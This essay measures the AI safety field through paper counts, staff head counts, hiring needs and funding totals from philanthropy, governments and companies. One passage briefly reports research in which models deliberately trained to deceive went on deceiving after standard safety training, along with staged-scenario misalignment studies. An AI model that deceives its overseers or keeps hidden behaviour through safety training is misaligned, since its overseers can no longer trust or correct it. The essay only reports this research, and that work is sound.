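A count of company papers can help outside funders avoid paying for work that companies already do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to count companies' safety papers in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They searched arXiv and the companies' websites for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if it was on a company's site or had a first author from the company, and if it helped with building systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The September 2024 version puts each of its 61 papers in one category.

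| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 21 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 17 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 8 |
| Safety evaluations | 7 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Safety by design (systems built to be safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs) | 2 |
| Honest AI | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, in order to study them) | 1 |
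| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 0 |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 |

The first two categories contain 62% of the papers. In the smallest categories, minor decisions about what to count determine whether the total is zero or two. The document's section headings give two papers for unlearning and three for honest AI, which don't match the table. The team left out papers on removing personal data from models because they have less to do with large-scale risks, though they may use similar techniques.

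Delaney and colleagues singled out model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as areas that companies seemed unlikely to take up, judging partly by the companies' incentives. Their count of zero papers on multi-agent safety was misleading even at the time. DeepMind had a team named "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" and had helped to build Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate. The search missed this work because some papers had a first author from elsewhere, were not on DeepMind's website, or had titles without the search terms. Delaney and colleagues did find the work, and they reported it next to the zero.

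The IAPS team's count is now more than two years old. Strauss and colleagues, whose data run eight months longer, still found hardly any company research on the safety of AI agents, whether alone or in groups. But they reused the IAPS team's collection of OpenAI and Anthropic papers, so their finding is only partly independent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found just six papers on the collective safety of many AI systems, but they counted only among the 163 papers that connect or contrast safety with ethics. Their main safety corpus includes work on collusion between agents.

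Research on model organisms was never as neglected as a count of one paper suggests. Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach, and their one paper in the count showed that models trained to deceive generally went on deceiving after standard safety training. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which has some of the same authors and puts existing models into staged situations. A strict coder might not count it because it doesn't train new models to misbehave, but a donor interested in model organisms would want to know about it. The count also understates the total effort on safety by design. It includes only two company papers, but a British government agency had already committed £59 million to one version of the approach by the time the IAPS team published.

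### When few papers means little work

Delaney and colleagues mention several reasons why companies don't publish research. Publishing could help competitors or foreign governments, or show attackers how a defence works, and companies may simply not want to write a paper. The total number of papers from several institutions seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues link this to a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind was holding back research to keep its competitive edge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, had also decided by 2020 to keep most of its work private.

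Secrecy makes the total number of published papers too low, and it probably distorts the proportions between topics too. A company can publish most interpretability research without much risk, but a paper on how its defences fail could help people trying to break them. Counts will tend to exaggerate the amount of interpretability research relative to some kinds of robustness research.

A donor who saw only paper counts may underestimate how many people work on safeguards. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their whole dataset, and two of those are about screening Google's advertisements. The 2025 shallow review's estimate of more than 100 FTEs suggests far more activity, although the periods covered by the two sources barely overlap.

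Work can also disappear from a count because it succeeds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful, so it became a normal part of building them. An engineer who improves it today may think of the job as product development, and may publish nothing or write an abstract that never mentions safety. A search for safety words would then find fewer papers on the topic even as more people worked on it.

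The opposite error, assuming that a large category has enough support, is just as easy to make. Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", which covers a good deal of ordinary product improvement. In the IAPS count, human feedback is the largest category, with 21 papers, about a third of the total. It includes RLHF, which companies would pay for anyway, and also debate, an early-stage method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to put a lot of effort into the category as a whole, but to be less attracted to techniques that still need years of research. A funder who decided from the count that human feedback had enough support might turn down the early-stage work that companies are likely to neglect.

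Papers also differ in value. Counting citations gives more weight to influential work. Strauss and colleagues found that, after adjusting for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of a university paper of being among the most cited 1%. But people cite papers for many reasons. Many of the 13,000 citations to OpenAI's paper on following instructions probably come from people who wanted to build a better chatbot, while a negative result that saved other researchers a year of work might have only ten citations.

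## How many people work on AI safety, and which skills are short?

A head count can include some of the work that a paper count misses, because teams that publish nothing still have staff. The most widely quoted head count is McAleese's, which he updated in September 2025.

### Counting people by organisation

For the 2025 edition, McAleese listed organisations he found with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and roughly guessed how many FTEs each had working on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organisations and about 500 non-technical FTEs at 49, which he rounds to 1,100 people. The largest technical entries are the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40) and METR (31), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. More than half of the technical organisations have five FTEs or fewer, including one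 that consists only of Steve Byrnes.

To estimate growth, McAleese added up the FTEs for each year since 2010. For technical FTEs he fitted an exponential curve, N(t) = N₀eᵏᵗ, which rises by the same percentage every year. The rate is 21%, so the number doubles about every 3.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.21). For non-technical FTEs he fitted a straight line and described it as growth of about 30% a year. The 30% must be an average, because a straight line adds the same number of people each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

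McAleese's headline totals imply faster technical growth than his curve does. Going from 300 FTEs in 2022 to 600 in 2025 is growth of 26% a year. The difference comes largely from how he estimated past staffing. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began with about one FTE and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he gave each organisation its current staff for every year since it began. Google DeepMind, for example, dates from 2010 and has 30 FTEs on the list, so he counted 30 there in 2010. He accepted a reader's point that this makes his early figures too high. High early figures make growth look slower. His 2022 model had a growth rate of 28% and predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about a fifth below his 2025 count.

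The new history assumes that each organisation's size stays constant, so all growth comes from new organisations. The entries for organisations that existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs, and going from 386 to 604 is only 16% a year. The original 300 isn't directly comparable with 604 because it included about 80 independent researchers, academics and others outside the listed organisations, a category McAleese dropped in 2025. Without them, the rise is from roughly 220 to 604.

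| Comparison of technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Published totals, without the 80 people outside organisations | 220 | 604 | 40% |
| 2025 list, with every organisation at its 2025 size | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Curve fitted to 2010–2025 | – | – | 21% |

The 16% estimate is probably too low, because some of the older organisations must have grown since 2022. The 40% estimate is probably too high, because the 2025 list includes groups that already existed in 2022 but weren't on the earlier list. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the training programme MATS, estimates in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that "deployed research talent" is growing by 25% a year. He doesn't explain how he measured this, and he gave McAleese data for the 2025 count, so his estimate only weakly supports a figure in the twenties.

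The fivefold rise in non-technical staff, from 100 to 500, is harder to believe, because a good part of it probably comes from a wider definition of who counts. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTEs in the published table. One of them, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, has 25 FTEs in the 2025 table, while McAleese estimated about 4 in 2022. An employee of the centre commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 were relevant to governing transformative AI.

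### Who the list leaves out

In the main objection to the count, a researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, argued that McAleese had included only people at AI safety organisations, which left out others who work on AI safety. Academics may work on safety full-time without calling it that or joining a safety organisation. The list also missed many Chinese groups, including some that call their work AI safety. Even for CHAI, McAleese counted 10 technical FTEs, where the researcher would have said 18.

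McAleese agreed that he was using staff at these organisations as a proxy for the field. His total leaves out an academic who spends half her time on alignment methods and half on ordinary benchmarks, although she should count as half an FTE. In a comment under an earlier post, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, he said he suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations, so the true number could be much higher.

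Some organizations are overcounted, such as Leverhulme, but the CHAI researcher expected the undercounting to be larger. The figures for AI companies suggest he is right. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together have 85 of the 604 technical FTEs, because McAleese counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability. The 2025 shallow review estimated that more than 500 FTEs worked on iterative alignment alone. Adding even 250 of them would raise McAleese's technical total by about 40%.

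Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen between editions, which suggested that he kept finding groups he had missed. The reader calculated that if this continued, the true current total would turn out to be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate. The change of method explains some of the upward revision, so this calculation probably overstates the undercount.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has published both lower and higher estimates. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI* (Hilton, 2023) estimated about 400 people (90% interval 200 to 1,000), about three quarters of them in technical research. Hilton thought another 800 or so worked in complementary roles, but was very unsure. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites McAleese's 1,100, says this may be an undercount, and estimates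 "a few thousand".

| Estimate | Who counts | People |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton, January 2023 | People working directly to prevent an existential catastrophe from AI | About 400 |
| 80,000 Hours, same estimate | The same, plus complementary roles | About 1,200 |
| *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Staff at organisations focused on AI safety or contributing significantly to it | About 1,100 |
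| 80,000 Hours, more recent | People working on major risks from AI, including risks other than power-seeking systems | A few thousand |

Hilton's estimate of 400 triples when he includes complementary roles, even with the same year and method. Much of the apparent growth from his 400 to the recent "few thousand" would come from a change of definition. The higher estimate also comes without a list of organisations, so readers can't check it as they did McAleese's. McAleese's count is better for tracking growth over time, as long as he revises past figures consistently, but "a few thousand" may well be closer to the actual number of people.

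The definition also affects comparisons with other causes. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) compares the few thousand people working on AI safety with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. Those figures cover all staff, including accountants and receptionists, so comparing them with a count of AI safety researchers alone would exaggerate the difference.

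No new field-wide count seems to have appeared by October 2026. Extending McAleese's 21% annual growth by a year gives about 730 technical FTEs, but recent hiring plans suggest that parts of his list are already out of date. He listed MATS at 20 FTEs, but in August 2026 it advertised for a recruiting lead to fill more than 40 roles a year and help double its team (*Recruiting Lead*, 2026). According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute that aims to have 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027. One hundred mathematicians would equal about a sixth of the technical FTEs McAleese counted.

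### Asking employers what they need

MATS has twice asked employers which positions they are struggling to fill, which a head count doesn't show. For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), MATS staff held 31 interviews of between 30 minutes and two hours with senior researchers, heads of organisations, strategists, funders and policy experts.

The 2024 team sorted people into three types. Connectors come up with new lines of research, Iterators run experiments within existing ones, and Amplifiers manage, communicate and help other researchers get more done. The large AI companies mostly wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs also wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 had begun to need Amplifiers too, presumably because a group of that size is too large to coordinate through informal conversations.

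John Teichman repeated the exercise for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, conducting 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. He interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work. MATS chose whom to approach, and because it raises money to train researchers, it has an interest in how employers describe the shortage.

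The biggest shortage in his interviews was of senior researchers who can supervise others. Suppose a group has three senior researchers, each able to supervise two juniors well. A grant that pays for ten junior salaries leaves four people without proper supervision. Groups in this position hire only people who can work independently from the start, so fewer juniors get the experience they need to become senior. Because a bad hire takes up so much of supervisors' limited attention, managers also trust their own experience of working with someone, or a colleague's recommendation, more than credentials or publications, which makes it harder for outsiders with good records to prove their ability.

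Many employers also wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and scope a project without constant guidance. Employers still favour Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over routine experiments. They also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, partly because of what they already saw among software engineers. Juniors often accept bad designs from coding agents that experienced engineers would notice, and somebody has to rewrite the code later.

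Nobody seems to have checked how accurate such forecasts are. When a reader asked whether the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS hadn't explicitly assessed it, but his impression was that the three types were still useful and the emphasis had shifted. Employers' forecasts of their own hiring deserve some weight, but AI tools have changed so quickly that I don't expect a five-year forecast to be reliable.

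Interviewees said that candidates for governance roles mostly lacked direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how a regulation gets written, and they can't learn this from reading alone. The work also requires explaining technical issues to non-experts and building relationships with people who disagree. Few of the interviews covered governance, so the evidence for this finding is weaker than for the one about senior researchers, and there is little other public information on what policy organisations need.

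Job boards are a useful check on interviews because they show which vacancies employers have advertised. By one tally, nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board listed information security skills, which Teichman's interviewees don't seem to have stressed. But companies need security staff to protect their business as well as to prevent a catastrophe. Teichman also found that AI companies mostly use existing staff for the engineering roles that involve putting safety methods into products, so those roles could be hard to fill and still never appear on a board.

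### Empty posts with hundreds of applicants

Posts in AI safety stay open for months, though not necessarily for lack of applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people who lead organisations or work on hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job.

This is partly because a large pool of applications may contain few good ones. Recruiters described CVs that matched the advert too perfectly to be real, and candidates who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well.

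But hiring practices also seem to waste good candidates. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. A senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some interviewers asked other applicants about events and programmes that only insiders would have attended. Others knew little about the profession they were assessing, and more applications from operations directors won't help an employer that can't recognise a good one.

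The two sides explain the problem differently, and the sample leans towards the applicants. Most applicants came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, so people with a frustrating story may have been more likely to respond. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. Their evidence shows that an unfilled post doesn't necessarily mean a shortage of capable people, but it can't show how often each explanation applies.

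The same distinction matters for managers and other generalists, such as programme leads and chiefs of staff. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called Amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building (attracting, training and placing people). Christopher Clay argued in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025) that almost all entry programmes aim at researchers, despite broad agreement that research isn't the field's most neglected career. Generalists therefore have fewer ways to show an employer that they understand the subject. In April 2026 two field-building organisations opened a residency for generalists. By several accounts, grantmakers are also in short supply.

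### Are founders scarce?

Kidd thinks the field has too few founders. He argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than founders do, and that funders have sometimes held back young organisations' growth. He thinks a good founder creates jobs and training for many other people, so losing one matters more than losing a researcher. He admits that his post contains "a lot of hot takes" with thin support, and that he has a conflict of interest because he is a founder.

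The objections under his post are about as strong as the case he makes. One commenter pointed out that existing organisations such as Anthropic and DeepMind can absorb plenty of people, so a lack of founders can't be what stops the field from growing. But he thought sending people to those organisations would often be bad for the world. He also worried that fast growth makes selection harder, because as more people compete for grants and places, more of them learn to look like good candidates. Another critic thought multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because the people a programme recruits tend to drift towards easier problems that don't matter.

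Kidd answered that MATS had raised its standards with every programme, accepting 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic's theory also predicts a falling acceptance rate, so these figures can't settle the dispute. Kidd also cited rising mentor ratings and scores on a coding test. The critic replied that mentors who mainly want machine learning skill will give high ratings to people who have it, whether or not they understand the risks. Kidd and the critic may want different things from a graduate, in which case they can't use a single score to judge whether quality has gone up.

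At least one large funder now acts as if founders are scarce. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that Coefficient Giving had launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations, with up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build it at scale. This offer is better evidence of demand for founders than a blog post, because the funder is prepared to pay. But it doesn't show how many capable founders were held back by a lack of money or status, and there seem to be no systematic data on this.

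### What happens to trainees

Besides interviews and job boards, a third source of information about the job market is where graduates of training programmes go. MATS says that about 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and about 10% founded an organisation in the field. These figures don't show how much the programme adds, because MATS picks a small fraction of its applicants, and many of those it accepts would probably have found safety jobs anyway. Measuring its effect would require comparing participants with similar applicants it narrowly rejected.

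Graduates from earlier years may also have had better odds than those entering now. MATS plans to take more than 300 fellows a year, in at least three cohorts of over 100 each, according to another job advert, *Program Talent Manager*. An unpublished estimate from spring 2026 puts the number of people completing research fellowships this year, across all programmes, at 2,000 to 2,500.

McAleese's growth rates suggest roughly how many of these fellows the listed organisations could hire. At 21% a year, the 604 technical FTEs would grow by about 127, and 30% growth in non-technical staff would bring the total to around 280 new positions. Turnover will create more openings, some fellows attend two programmes, and others go to universities and companies that McAleese undercounts. Even so, it is hard to see how 80% of 2,000 fellows could find jobs in a field growing at this rate. Either the field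 is much larger than his list, or many of this year's fellows will end up doing something else.

There is much less evidence on less selective courses. BlueDot, which runs introductory AI safety courses, has also reported a need for senior researchers, but figures on how many of its students get safety jobs would be more useful to someone deciding whether to enrol. A high figure from MATS doesn't show that students on a short online course that accepts most applicants have good prospects.

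### Choosing a career from a list of shortages

Suppose our engineer reads that the field lacks senior researchers, founders and people with government experience. She is none of these, and she can't judge from the list how good she would be in any of these roles. But she has worked for years on a large production codebase, and Teichman's interviewees said that many candidates for technical jobs can't navigate one. She might therefore contribute more as a senior engineer on a safety team than as a beginner in policy.

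She can compare her options with a rough calculation. Suppose a policy job would do twice as much good as an engineering job, but she thinks she has a 10% chance of getting the policy job and doing it well, against 40% for the engineering job. If doing the engineering job well is worth 1, the expected value is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for policy and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for engineering. The inputs are guesses, but the example suggests that a reported gap has to be very large to make up for poor personal fit. Qureshi similarly advises readers to look for a role on AI risks that really suits them, rather than telling everyone to drop what they are doing.

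She should also consider who would get the job if she didn't. If the employer has 20 other candidates who are nearly as good, hiring her adds only the small difference between her and the next person, but if the post would otherwise stay empty for eight months, she adds most of eight months' work. A survey of shortages can't show which is true of a particular vacancy, but a hiring manager often knows, so she can ask how long the post has been open and whether anyone else is close to an offer.

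Training takes time, so people who retrain have to guess what employers will want when they finish. Teichman held his interviews in late 2025. Someone who reads his findings in late 2026 and retrains for two years will look for work in late 2028 or 2029. His interviewees' forecasts suggest that demand for junior technical work may already be falling by then. A five-year doctorate started in late 2026 would last until late 2031. Skills that several kinds of employer want, such as managing people, explaining technical matters or judging the quality of AI-written code, are a safer choice than skills specific to one type of job. The value of long training also depends on AI timelines.

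If a thousand people read the same list and retrain for the same fifty jobs, the shortage will disappear before most of them are ready, and each will have given up whatever else they could have done. The 670 applications for a special projects job show how quickly a general call for talent can attract applicants. This kind of oversupply is more likely in jobs open to anyone with a good degree than in those that require ten years in a ministry or a record of running research teams. An experienced civil servant therefore has more reason to take a reported shortage in her own field seriously than a recent graduate does.

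The decision should also take into account what a career changer loses if the attempt fails. Seven of the career changers interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had reached a point where they felt they couldn't keep going, and most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and events. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes how the field also loses willing candidates, who eventually take other work because they need an income. Some employers told Teichman they would like to hire through four-week work trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people. Until such trials become common, our engineer could contribute to a safety team's public code in her evenings before she gives up her salary. That would give her some idea of whether she likes the work and is good at it, and might earn her a recommendation that employers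 trust.

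## How much money goes into AI safety, and from whom?

The main charitable funders of AI safety gave about $540 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals are sums of figures in a funder bulletin that one person compiled in the summer of 2026, mostly from public statements. They exclude government funding and AI companies' spending on their own research, and some of the 2026 figures are based on little more than a job advert.

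### Adding up grants

Larger foundations publish databases with the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant. People tallying AI safety funding add up the grants that fit their definition of the field. For smaller funders, which often have no database, they rely on annual reports, interviews and announcements. AI companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety, so outsiders guess how many people work on it and multiply by the cost of an employee.

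Regranted money is easy to count twice. In 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $3.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. The fund paid out $6.7 million that year. Adding the two funders' totals counts up to $3.1 million twice. Leaving out Open Philanthropy's grant to the fund avoids this, but whoever compiles the total has to know who funds each regrantor, and regrantors don't always publish that.

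Counting pledges can produce much larger errors. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, pledged about $160 million when it launched in February 2022. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of recent grants had to give the money back. The fund's AI safety grants totaled between $19 million and $32 million, depending on which ones you count.

The year a grant is awarded can also differ from the years in which it is spent. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million to CHAI, the Berkeley centre, for five years of work. A database that records grants by award year shows $11 million in 2021 and nothing for the next four years, although the centre was spending the money throughout. Also in 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on AI risk, received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million. That is about eight times Open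 Philanthropy's highest recorded annual total for technical safety up to 2024, and counting it as 2021 spending would make it look as if funding had collapsed afterwards.

A tally of AI safety funding will be too low because some grants are unpublished, and an outsider can't correct for them. Even one funder's spending in a single year can be hard to establish. For Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2024, its database lists about $28 million, a staff member has put the total at $40 million, and the organisation itself has said about $50 million. Unpublished grants and different views of what counts as technical may each explain part of the gap.

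### Nine funders in 2025 and 2026

The bulletin covers eleven funders. The table shows the nine that have a figure for each year, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Growth in its published total from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess from $130 million granted so far and a plan to give $1 billion across all causes |
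| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Midpoint of an announced range of $20–40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Forecast |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Guess, because one of its 2026 calls has no published total |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | Plan to give ten times the $400,000 it had already granted |
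| **Total** | **541** | **1,780** | |

The other two each have a single yearly estimate. The estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is $10 million because it raised $30 million over three years, but it hasn't reported how much of that it spent. The Long-Term Future Fund's $3 million is a guess, since it hasn't published a payout report for a long time. Including both raises either total by $13 million.

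On these figures, charitable funding more than triples in a year. Nearly all of the increase (about $1.2 billion) comes from the first four rows, whose 2026 figures were all made before the year ended. Longview advises wealthy donors, mostly by recommending grants. If its donors gave nothing after June, its 2026 figure would be $177 million and the total would fall to about $1.6 billion. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, also funds animal welfare, so its $100 million may not all be for AI safety.

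Some money appears in more than one row of the table. Coefficient Giving may fund BlueDot, for example, and Lightcone Commons gets its first money from donors who also support other funds listed. Even if every dollar listed for Lightcone, Manifund and BlueDot were a repeat, the 2026 total would drop by only $30 million, or less than 2%. Overlap with Longview could be larger. An overview of AI safety funding from 2023 left Longview out partly because much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. If a third of Longview's 2026 figure still came from there, the table would count about $117 million twice.

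The table also omits some funding. Coefficient Giving's $400 million includes only public grants, and the table has no row for the Future of Life Institute or the Navigation Fund, a foundation whose grants across several causes had passed $60 million a year by 2025.

The table shows that the field depends heavily on one organisation, Coefficient Giving, which provided 74% of the 2025 total and would provide 56% in 2026 if all the forecasts came true. A map that counted grants instead of dollars would hide this, because Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 and Coefficient Giving made 226. The average grant was about $26,000 at Manifund and $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving.

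Older estimates are much lower. One is about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, and another is about $40 million for 2019 spending by the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. According to the 2023 overview, later updated, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4 million. In the 2025 figures, the same three funders total nearly $440 million. This comparison slightly exaggerates the growth, because Coefficient Giving's $400 million includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

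### A longer history with a smaller total

Another compilation from 2026 documents 323 events in the field's history from 2005 to June 2026, including foundings, papers, policy statements and grants. It itemises 79 grants worth $764 million. About $335 million of that dates from 2024 to June 2026, well below the bulletin's total for 2025 alone.

The two totals conflict mainly because the history records so few grants. Coefficient Giving made nearly three times as many grants in 2025 as the history records for all funders combined over two decades. The history's compiler found no AI total for Coefficient Giving in 2025, whereas the bulletin's compiler added up the public grants. The history also includes government programmes, which the bulletin leaves out, so neither total contains the other. Adding them together would count much of the money twice and still miss most of the small grants.

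It claims that governments began giving more per year than philanthropists around 2023. Of the $764 million, about $415 million came from philanthropists, $339 million from governments and $9 million from a fund set up by AI companies. Governments have given less in total, but nearly all of their money dates from 2023 or later. The claim is plausible for 2023. In April of that year the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce on advanced AI, while Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave about $88 million over the year, even counting the latter's grants to other causes.

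The claim is almost certainly wrong for 2025, because Coefficient Giving's public grants that year exceed all the government money in the history. But governments did become a serious second source of funding after 2023. Before that, the field relied on a handful of private donors.

The history also compares grants with papers. It counts $1 million in grants for interpretability, but about 37 times as many papers on the topic as that sum would predict from the field's average. In governance, by contrast, money grew ahead of publications. The mismatch for interpretability is mostly an artefact of uncounted funding. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the non-profit EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability research, more than twice the history's total for the topic. Anthropic and other companies also pay for their own interpretability research, which doesn't appear in grant data.

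The governance figures have a similar omission. They rise from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, which is described as a 46-fold increase, but they leave out the $55 million over five years that Open Philanthropy committed in 2019 to start a policy centre at Georgetown University. Spread evenly, that is $11 million a year, and including it would make most of the reported growth much more gradual.

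Rankings of topics by funding are just as fragile. The history assigns $326 million to field-building and $97 million to evaluations. It counts the British taskforce as field-building, but Canada's and Australia's institutes as evaluations. The British body became known for testing models, and counting its £100 million as evaluations would put that category ahead, with about $222 million to field-building's $201 million.

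The broader observation that funding and paper counts don't rise and fall together is better supported. The history's count of distinct safety papers grew from 351 in 2021 to 890 in 2023, while Open Philanthropy's recorded giving fell. Some of that fall only reflects how multi-year grants, like the one to CHAI, are recorded. A donor can't infer from these data that a topic with many papers and few recorded grants is short of money.

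### What governments pay for

Government budgets usually cover several years. Canada's $36.5 million is for five years and Australia's $19.7 million is for four, or about $7 million and $5 million a year. The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, has an annual budget of about £50 million, or $62 million at the same exchange rate. ARIA, a British research agency, is providing up to £59 million ($74 million) over the life of its programme on safety by design.

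These amounts need to be converted to annual figures before they can be compared with those in the bulletin. Even if ARIA had spent its whole $74 million in 2025, and the American institute and the EU's AI Office had each spent the roughly $10 million listed for them in the history, the total including the British, Canadian and Australian institutes would be about $170 million, well under half of Coefficient Giving's public grants.

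Some of the money counted as government funding comes from private sources. The UK institute's entry in the history includes about $34 million for the Alignment Project, an international programme it leads that funds alignment research. Part of that overlaps with money from OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences. In the US, the National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on safe learning systems included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Counting such programmes under both the government and each partner inflates the total and makes governments look more independent of private donors than they are.

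Spending on ordinary university research is even harder to estimate, because a general computer science grant may pay for a doctorate on alignment without mentioning safety. The 2023 overview estimated academia's annual contribution at between $220,000 and $64 million. The low figure covers only academics close to effective altruism, while the high figure includes many others whose work is relevant.

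### Safety spending inside companies

The same overview estimated that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company, together spent about $32 million a year on safety, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate was based on guesses that each company had between 5 and 40 people working on safety, and that each person cost $300,000 to $600,000 a year, or roughly twice their salary, once taxes, offices and computing were included.

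A more recent head count raises the figure, but the size of the increase depends almost entirely on who is counted as safety staff. At $600,000 each, McAleese's 85 safety staff at the three large companies would cost $51 million a year. Including the 500 or more people whom the shallow review classified under iterative alignment would bring the cost to about $350 million. Their work makes models more reliable but also easier to sell, and there is no accounting rule for deciding what fraction of their time to count as safety.

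Computing power may be a bigger expense than salaries. Safety researchers at large companies share computing clusters with other teams, and outsiders can't see how much they get. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a new team working on how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. Nobody has put a dollar figure on the promise, so funding totals don't include it, though it might have been worth more than all the AI safety grants made in 2023.

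Five start-ups that work on the safety or security of AI have raised about $268 million in venture capital. The money pays for research, including $50 million for the interpretability company Goodfire, but investors expect a return and will steer the research towards products. The largest recipient, Protect AI, raised $108.5 million. It sells security tools and now belongs to the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks. Including these investments would raise the history's $764 million figure by 35%, so it makes sense that the history keeps them separate.

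### The expected wave of AI wealth

These sums are small beside what some people expect the owners and employees of AI companies to give. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, predicted that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations. Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, had estimated a similar figure in May, at least $37 billion a year, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

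Both figures cover giving to all causes. If 1% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient Giving's public grants in 2025, but neither forecast gives a basis for estimating the share. Berger's forecast assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic did so in November 2026. OpenAI hopes to follow in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*.

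*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three possible streams of giving created by the Anthropic listing. The company has put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. About half of its employees have joined a donation programme and pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic matches at up to three shares for one. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

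At $95 a share, the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $156 billion, not including the founders' promise. The table shows their value at other prices. Its last two rows multiply the same number of shares by prices from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the fund, employee pledges and match |
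|---|---|---|
| 18 November, listing price | $83.00 | $136 billion |
| 19 November, early trading | About $95 | $156 billion |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | $144 billion |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 | About $121 billion |
| 3 December, record | $122.18 | About $200 billion |

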